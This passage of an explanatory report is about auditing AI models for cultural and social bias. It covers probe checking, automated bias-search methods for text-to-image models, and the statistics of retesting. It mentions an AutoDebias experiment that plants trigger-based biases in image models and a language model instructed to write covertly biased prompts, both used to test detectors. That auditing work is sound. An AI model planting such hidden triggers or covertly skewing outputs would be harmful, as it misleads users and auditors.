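| o3-mini | 72.4% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o went from last to first. The scores on the human-written set are consistent with it having only about 116 questions, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance.

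Auditors should worry more that expert review didn't reveal the problem. Gill and colleagues showed human- and model-written questions side by side to 16 language-technology researchers, who judged slightly more of the model's questions valid. The model had followed the instructions closely, and its simple questions had fewer small flaws. Reviewers who approve drafts one at a time can tell whether each is acceptable, but they can't see that the whole batch is easy or omits topics such as rambak crackers.

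### Checking a probe before it joins the set

An auditor therefore has to check the batch as well as each probe. Novelty is the easiest thing to check automatically. Software can find the closest existing probe by wording and meaning, and a person can then decide whether the two test the same thing. The person is necessary because similarity is an unreliable sign of duplication. "Who starts eating first?" and "Must the youngest wait for the eldest?" share hardly any words but test the same custom. Two questions about leaving food on a plate, one set in China and one in Japan, are almost identical but have different answers.

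To check whether gold answers are correct, it is better to have local people answer the questions without seeing the gold answers than to ask whether they approve of them, because people may accept a plausible answer without much thought. Putri and colleagues gave each human-written question to five people who hadn't written it, and dropped it if more than three called it ambiguous. If answers split by region or religion, the auditor can accept several answers or name the group in the question. The auditor can also include a few questions with deliberately wrong gold answers and count how many the checkers catch.

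Value probes have no gold answer, so the checkers should explain in their own words what the question means. For paired claims like BiasLab's, they should also confirm that swapping the sides hasn't made one version ruder or stranger than the other.

Auditors can control the spread of probes more easily if they set quotas for topics, regions and kinds of task before anyone starts writing. Landmarks and historical events make up about 90 per cent of SCALE, so an audit that sampled from it at random would mostly measure those two subjects. Limiting the number of probes per writer prevents one person from dominating the set, and counting the writers by age, sex and region shows whose version of the culture it contains. If a quota stays empty, the auditor should find people who can fill it, because asking the model for more drafts is likely to produce more of what it has already written.

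Finally, the auditor should try the new probes on several models, but only to find broken questions and estimate how hard the batch is. Dropping every probe that the models answer correctly would bring back the selection problem raised by Tuguesice-PT.

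## Searching automatically for probes and unknown biases

An automatic search uses the audited model's outputs to choose what to try next, while probes written in advance by people or language models rely on guesses about where the audited model will go wrong. If pictures of a family dinner look more American when the prompt mentions candles, the search tries more prompts with candles and may find one that nobody would have thought to write. Researchers have mostly tested such searches on gender and race in pictures, so a cultural auditor would have to adapt them.

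### What the auditor fixes in advance

Open-set bias discovery means searching for biases without a fixed list of what to look for. These searches vary widely in how much they leave open. For example, an auditor studying pictures of dinners could fix the prompts ("a family having dinner"), the attribute (the country where the dinner seems to take place) and the groups (Japan, Nigeria and the United States), or leave some of these open.

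*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) presents Bias-Guided Prompt Search, which fixes the attribute and the groups and searches for prompts. In OpenBias (D'Incà and colleagues, 2024), the auditor instead supplies the prompts, and a language model suggests which attributes might be biased. TIBET, by Chinchure and colleagues, also relies on a language model's suggestions.

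*Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, 2025) presents ViBEx, a tool in which a person makes the suggestions. For text, *StereoTales* (2026) fixes a list of personal traits and looks for traits that occur together in stories. *MINETHEGAP* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) specifies the least in advance, since its search starts without a set of prompts or an attribute.

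| Method | Prompts | Attribute | Groups or categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Guided Prompt Search | Searched for | Fixed | Fixed |
| OpenBias and TIBET | Fixed | A language model suggests it | A language model suggests them |
| ViBEx | Fixed | A person suggests it | Fixed pair |
| *StereoTales* | Fixed | Fixed list | Fixed list |
| MineTheGap | Searched for | Open | Open |

Even MineTheGap isn't fully unsupervised. A language model follows written instructions to generate short prompts about everyday objects, people and nature. The same model lists the variety a good set of pictures would show, and another model compares the pictures with that list. Each of these choices limits what the search can find.

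### Steering a language model towards biased prompts

In Bias-Guided Prompt Search, a small language model, Mistral 7B, writes a prompt for a photo of a person, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its instructions tell it not to mention the person's gender. After each token, the image model starts drawing the unfinished prompt, and a simple classifier estimates from the image model's internal activity whether the person will be a man or a woman. The search looks for the prompt that scores highest on this formula:

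J(a, s) = log P(s) + λ · log[(1/K) Σ P(a | s, noiseᵢ)]

The prompt is s, and a is the group the auditor is looking for, such as men. P(s) is the probability that the language model would write this prompt by itself, which keeps the wording natural and discourages prompts that break the instructions. The second term is the classifier's estimate of how likely the picture is to show someone from group a. Image models start each picture from random noise, so the researchers average this estimate over K different starting points. The weight λ sets how much bias counts compared with natural wording.

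Suppose "a baker holding warm bread" has a log-probability of −20 and an average classifier score of 0.6, while "a baker holding heavy sacks" has −25 and 0.9. With λ at 10, the totals are −25.1 and −26.1, so the search selects the more natural prompt, "warm bread". With λ at 100, the totals are −71.1 and −35.5, so it selects "heavy sacks".

Checking every possible prompt would take far too long, so the researchers use beam search. At each step, the software extends the ten best unfinished prompts into 100 candidates, scores them and keeps the best ten, until the prompts end or reach 20 tokens. Because ordinary beam search would return the same prompt every time, the researchers draw the candidates partly at random, especially the first token, which strongly influences the rest. With ten starting points per candidate, one finished prompt takes 20,000 runs of the image network, or about 2.4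 minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

The method needs access to the image model's internal activity and a classifier trained on it. Outsiders can get both for an open model but not for a commercial product that returns only pictures.

### What the search added

Plitsis and colleagues generated 100 prompts per condition, removed those that revealed the person's gender, and made ten new images from each remaining prompt. A separate classifier labelled the faces by gender. The table shows the percentage labelled as men when the search targeted men. For Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, it gives the result from the best of several settings.

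| Image model | Human-written prompts | Language model alone | Language model told to favour men | Searched prompts | Searched prompts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 53 | 69 | 85 | 91 | 17 |
| The same, debiased by fine-tuning | 49 | 59 | 73 | 76 | 22 |
| The same, debiased with DiffLens | 31 | 44 | 46 | 67 | 10 |
| Flux | – | 55 | 81 | 68 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | – | 51 | 79 | 71 | 7 |

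The model fine-tuned to reduce bias drew men in 49 per cent of pictures when human-written prompts asked for the face of someone in a given occupation. An auditor who used only those prompts would have concluded that the debiasing had worked. On prompts found by automatic search, the model drew men in 76 per cent of pictures, though this figure excludes the 22 per cent of those prompts that revealed the person's gender.

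Most of that increase didn't require a search. When the researchers told Mistral to favour men subtly while appearing neutral, the fine-tuned model drew men in 73 per cent of pictures. The three-point difference from the search result is within the margin of error, and only 2 per cent of the prompts revealed gender. On Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the plain instruction did better than the search, though the team used only one starting point per candidate for those models to save computing time. The search had its clearest advantage on the DiffLens model, where it raised the share of men to 67 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the instruction.

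When the search looked for prompts that produce women on the fine-tuned model, only 42 per cent of the people pictured were women, compared with 51 per cent for human-written prompts. Mistral's own prompts gave 36 per cent women, so the search had to start from scenes that already favoured men. The results for race on this model were also weak. White people appeared in 40 per cent of pictures from searched prompts and 54 per cent of pictures from the instructed language model's prompts.

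An auditor should therefore try the instruction first, since it costs almost nothing and works on any product that accepts prompts.

The search finds specific wordings that an auditor can examine. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew men for 58 per cent of "artist" prompts, but for 79 per cent when the artist was "focusing intently", and it drew women for 84 per cent when the artist was "ethereally beautiful". But many of the prompts found this way are odd. GPT-5 rated their plausibility at 2.60, compared with 3.80 for the human-written ones. An alternative method that optimises the words mathematically did much worse and produced strings such as "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody".

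The filter for revealing prompts matters a great deal here. One of the team's published examples of a hidden bias describes a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being", and the word "her" reveals the doctor's gender.

The same difficulty would be worse in a cultural version. An auditor could train a classifier to tell Nigerian dinners from American ones and instruct the language model not to name a country. The search would probably soon produce "a family sharing jollof rice", which names no country but points to West Africa as clearly as "her" points to a woman. A rule against naming dishes would help, but the auditor would then have to decide whether to ban mentions of chopsticks, saying grace and eating with the right hand. Somebody would also have to label the training pictures, and the search results would reflect that person's idea of a Nigerian dinner.

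### Biases that a language model suggests

OpenBias doesn't need a classifier for each attribute. The auditor gives it a collection of captions, and it works in three steps:

1. A language model reads each caption and suggests attributes that might be biased, with a question and a set of possible answers for each.
2. The image model draws pictures from the captions, and a visual question-answering model answers the questions about each picture.
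3. The software combines the answers across related pictures and measures how unevenly they fall.

For the caption "a family having dinner", the language model might suggest cutlery, with the answers "forks", "chopsticks" and "hands". If the second model outputs "forks" for 45 of 50 pictures, OpenBias reports a strong bias. It counts a model as unbiased only if the model produces every answer equally often, so the result depends on which answers are listed, as with the even split between 12 cultures.

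OpenBias won't detect that the mother serves the food in every picture unless the language model lists who serves it as something to check. Researchers usually can't measure how much a detector misses in this way, because they don't have a complete list of a model's biases. In *AutoDebias*, Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) therefore planted biases, training 17 versions of an image model to add an unrelated detail when a prompt contained certain pairs of words. One version drew a bald man whenever the prompt mentioned a president and writing.

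OpenBias detected 46.6 per cent of cases in the category covering gender, race and age, and 15.6 per cent of those involving headwear. The 31.1 per cent average that Cai and colleagues report covers only these two of their five categories, because they give OpenBias no score for hairstyles, facial features or accessories. Their own detector, which examines the pictures before suggesting biases, reached 91.6 per cent with ten example pictures and 68.1 per cent with three.

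These figures probably overstate how well the new detector works. People selected pictures that showed only the planted bias, and the planted details appeared in roughly 90 per cent of the poisoned models' pictures, more consistently than many natural biases do. A Gemini model also judged whether another Gemini model had found the right answer. The design would still be very useful in a cultural audit. An auditor could train an open image model to add a samovar whenever a prompt mentions a grandmother and an evening, then check whether the search finds this bias.

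### Searching without naming an attribute

MineTheGap uses a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly keeps the best candidates and varies them. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, first writes 15 short prompts. The software scores them for bias and keeps the five most biased. Llama then writes two altered versions of each, which might change "a doctor" to "a dentist", and adds five new random prompts to keep the search from getting stuck on one subject. These 15 prompts then go through the same process.

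To score a prompt, the image model draws 15 pictures of it, and Llama writes 15 more detailed versions that cover different ways of reading it. For "a photo of a doctor", these include a female doctor, a male doctor and a doctor in a busy emergency room. The CLIP model then measures the similarity Sᵢⱼ between each text i and each picture j:

score = ½ [Q(maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ) + Q(maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ)] / average of all Sᵢⱼ

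The first part takes the best-matching picture for each text, and the second takes the best-matching text for each picture. Q is the fourth-lowest of the 15 values, so a few poor matches don't determine the result. A lower score means more bias.

If the two Q values are 0.27 and 0.29 and the average similarity is 0.25, the score is 0.28 / 0.25, or 1.12. If the image model instead draws 15 nearly identical pictures, no picture suits a given text much better than the others, so the best matches fall towards the average. If both Q values drop to 0.255, the score is 1.02. In the tests that Cohen and colleagues ran to choose their settings, the most biased prompts scored between about 1.01 and 1.02.

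The score also indicates what is missing from the images. None of the 15 doctors that FLUX.1 Schnell generated was a woman, and the text about a female doctor was among the four worst matches.

The most open search in the table found social biases mainly after the researchers had named the attributes to vary. Without that guidance, it mostly found repetitive scenery. FLUX.1 Schnell always put a playing dog on grass, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 always showed violets in close-up. Across the four image models in the main experiments, the missing concepts most often concerned the setting. The examples of all-male scientists and all-white toddlers came from runs in which the researchers had restricted the prompts to people and told Llama to vary gender, race and age.

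A cultural auditor could similarly tell Llama to set each dinner in a different country. If Llama listed Italy, Japan and Mexico but never Chad, the audit wouldn't detect that an image model couldn't draw a Chadian dinner.

Cohen and colleagues checked the score in two ways. First, they compared it with the gender imbalance in American employment statistics for 40 occupations and found a rank correlation of 0.72, against 0.64 for OpenBias. With so few occupations, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The 15 texts for each occupation were combinations of gender and race, so this check supports the version that is given the biases to look for. Second, to test the open version, they had people compare pictures from a searched prompt with pictures from a random one. A majority thought the searched prompt's pictures were less biased in only four of 40 comparisons.

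### The criticism of OpenBias

Cohen and colleagues mainly criticise OpenBias for basing its questions on the caption, because those questions may not suit the pictures. For a caption about a person holding a hot dog with onions, OpenBias generated questions about the person's gender, age and activity, but the pictures showed no person whose gender or age the second model could judge. MineTheGap listed concepts missing from the pictures, including locations and a child. OpenBias came up with only 19 different kinds of bias when the team gave it 200 prompts that MineTheGap had found.

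The complaint about timing is convincing, and the planted biases support it because a detector that looked at the pictures first did much better on them. The comparison on 200 prompts is less fair because MineTheGap selected them using its own score. Some of the supposed misses are also doubtful. For the prompt "A lioness walking in tall grass", Llama's versions included a lioness "strolling in a landscape of tall grass" and one moving through "a sea of tall grass". These hardly differ from the original, so it isn't clear what an unbiased image model should have drawn.

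### What experts noticed in the pictures

ViBEx lets a person look for differences that a language model might not suggest. The user starts with 50 pictures for each of two groups, such as women and men or Germany and Nigeria, and types anything that seems to differ between them, such as "bright colours". CLIP estimates within a second or two which group's pictures match the phrase better. The user can also generate five pictures of "a happy person" and check whether they look more like the women or the men.

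Eschner and colleagues gave the tool and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 to four experts in AI, media ethics and digital humanism. The experts listed 24 differences, 20 about gender and four about Germany and Nigeria. The researchers then ran the first step of TIBET, in which GPT-3.5 reads the prompts and suggests possible biases. Its suggestions covered half of the experts' list. They included broad subjects such as age group and occupation, but missed "happy", "bright colours", the greenery in the German pictures and the sand-coloured tones in the Nigerian ones.

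TIBET worked only from the prompts, so this shows the value of looking at the images more than the value of human judgement. A current vision-language model might well notice the sand-coloured tones too.

The researchers then retested the findings about gender on 1,000 new pictures. All four findings that had come from newly generated pictures held up, including that "a happy person" tends to be a man. Experts had also noticed differences between the original pictures of women and men, but most of those that leaned towards women did not hold up. For example, they had associated bare skin and naked shoulders with women, but the new pictures leaned towards men.

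These failures may not mean that the experts were wrong, because the retest measured something different. Suppose bare shoulders appear in 30 per cent of a model's pictures of women and 10 per cent of its pictures of men, but the model draws men 80 per cent of the time when the prompt doesn't specify gender. Out of 100 such pictures, about six will show women with bare shoulders and eight will show men with them. Most of the people with bare shoulders are therefore men, even though bare shoulders are three times as common among the women. Eschner and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion 3's general tendency to draw men explains the result.

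The same mistake is possible with countries. "Pictures of Nigeria show traditional clothing" and "pictures of traditional clothing show Nigeria" are separate claims, and an auditor has to retest the one the search suggested. The team didn't retest any of the four findings about Germany and Nigeria.

### Patterns across 650,000 stories

*StereoTales* looks for unexpected patterns in text on a much larger scale. It collected stories from 23 language models in ten languages, using prompts that people had translated and adapted to each culture. Each story's main character gets a profile covering 19 traits, with 79 possible values in total. Statistical tests then identify combinations that occur more often than expected. The tests found 1,580 associations, and 247 people in the United Kingdom helped to rate how harmful they were.

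The auditor doesn't have to suspect any particular combination, which helps because 79 values can form up to about 3,000 pairs. But the search can't find anything about a trait that isn't on the list. The traits are social characteristics, so the results concern social stereotypes more than food, manners or other cultural details.

StereoTales (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful associations in models' stories usually appear in only one language or are shared within a cultural region. The stories tend to target groups that face prejudice where the prompt's language is spoken. Translating a list of English stereotypes would therefore miss many of these associations.

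It also makes the choice of raters a weakness. People in the United Kingdom can recognise many insults, but they may not know why pairing a particular surname with a particular job is hurtful elsewhere. Most of them would probably miss the stereotypes in the Singaporean prisoners' names, for example.

### Retesting what a search finds

An auditor who tests enough possible biases will, by chance, find some that aren't real. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 possible biases, of which 40 are real. The test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real bias (its power) and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging one that isn't real.

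| | Real biases | False finds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 40 | 960 (no real bias) | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the search | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Still flagged after a retest on fresh outputs | about 26 | about 2 | about 28 |

Although the test wrongly flags only 5 per cent of harmless candidates, 48 of the 80 candidates it flags are false positives, because harmless candidates far outnumber real biases. Retesting the 80 on newly generated outputs removes nearly all the false positives, but it also loses about six real biases, in addition to the eight that the search missed. An auditor can keep more of the real biases by generating more outputs per candidate in the retest, which is practical for 80 candidates even if it wasn't for 1,000.

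The auditor has to check a suspected bias on newly generated pictures, because a pattern that arose by chance in the original pictures will still be there if the auditor reanalyses them.

Retesting with new pictures doesn't help if the judge model makes the same mistake every time. In ViBEx, the picture that CLIP matched most strongly with "black person" was a dark silhouette, and CLIP would have made the same error on a new batch of silhouettes. If ten of the 48 false finds came from errors like this and passed every retest, about 12 of the 38 surviving finds would be false. The retest therefore also needs a different judge, preferably a person for at least some of the outputs.

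Ten pictures are also too few to judge a single prompt reliably. If 100 prompts each produce men 70 per cent of the time, about three of them will produce ten men out of ten by chance. Plitsis and colleagues list "a hipster barista" in a plaid shirt among their male-biased prompts, with men in every picture, but the true figure could be much lower. They also list "a violinist in a quiet, sunlit studio", at 56 per cent women, both as a prompt that favours women and as a balanced one. Averages over a whole set of prompts, such as the 76 per cent, are much more reliable because they come from hundreds of pictures generated after the search had finished.

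### A bias that exists and a bias that is common

A search chooses prompts because they produce biased outputs, so its results can't show how often users see such outputs. The 76 per cent figure for searched prompts is good evidence that the fine-tuned image model is still biased towards men in some situations, but not that 76 per cent of the people it draws overall are men.

If one user prompt in 1,000 resembled the searched ones and the rest behaved like the human-written set, the overall share of men would rise from 49 per cent to 49.03. If one in five resembled them, it would rise to 54.4 per cent. To find out which is closer to the truth, the auditor needs a sample of real user prompts, which no number of searched prompts can replace. The low plausibility ratings suggest that many of the searched prompts are rare in practice.

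A rare bias can still be serious. If an image model produces something degrading when asked about a small ethnic group, people in that group will care little that hardly anyone else makes the request. The auditor should then report the prompt and the result without expressing them as a percentage of the model's behaviour.

A search that finds no bias is weak evidence that the audited model has none. The search covers only prompts that its language model is likely to write, and Mistral's difficulty in finding prompts that favour women shows how much this can matter. An auditor can plant a known bias in an open model, as Cai and colleagues did, and report how often the search finds it.

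Searched prompts need further work before they can serve as standardised probes. When Cohen and colleagues tried each model's prompts on all four models, every model looked most biased on the prompts found for it. Pooling the prompts and giving all of them to every model is therefore fairer. On the pooled prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the least biased and FLUX.1 Schnell the most. A fifth model added later would still have an unfair advantage, because none of the prompts were found by searching for its weaknesses.

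Developers can also use the prompts found by a search to repair a model. Plitsis and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model for 2,000 more steps on searched prompts. Its share of men under the strongest search setting was then 47 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for a model trained on standard prompts. An auditor then needs new prompts to test whether the repair extends beyond those used in training.

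### Why people from the culture still have to judge

The software in these searches can show that a detail is unusually common, but not that it is wrong. Eschner and colleagues distinguish a bias from a harmless association, such as men having beards, and leave the user to decide which is which. Two of their experts found that traditional clothing was associated with Nigeria, and one noticed that it appeared on Nigerian women but not on German women. The statistics would look much the same whether the clothing was a respectful choice for a wedding or a stereotype applied to people waiting for a bus.

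People who live in Nigeria could tell these apart and say whether the clothes mix garments from different peoples. To test how reliable their judgements are, an auditor could show them a mix of flagged and unflagged pictures without revealing which are which. If they object to both kinds equally often, the search has found a statistical pattern but not the problem that bothers them.

Their objections to the unflagged pictures also point to faults that the search missed. If several people say the food is right but nobody would serve it in that order, the auditor can write a probe about the order of the meal.
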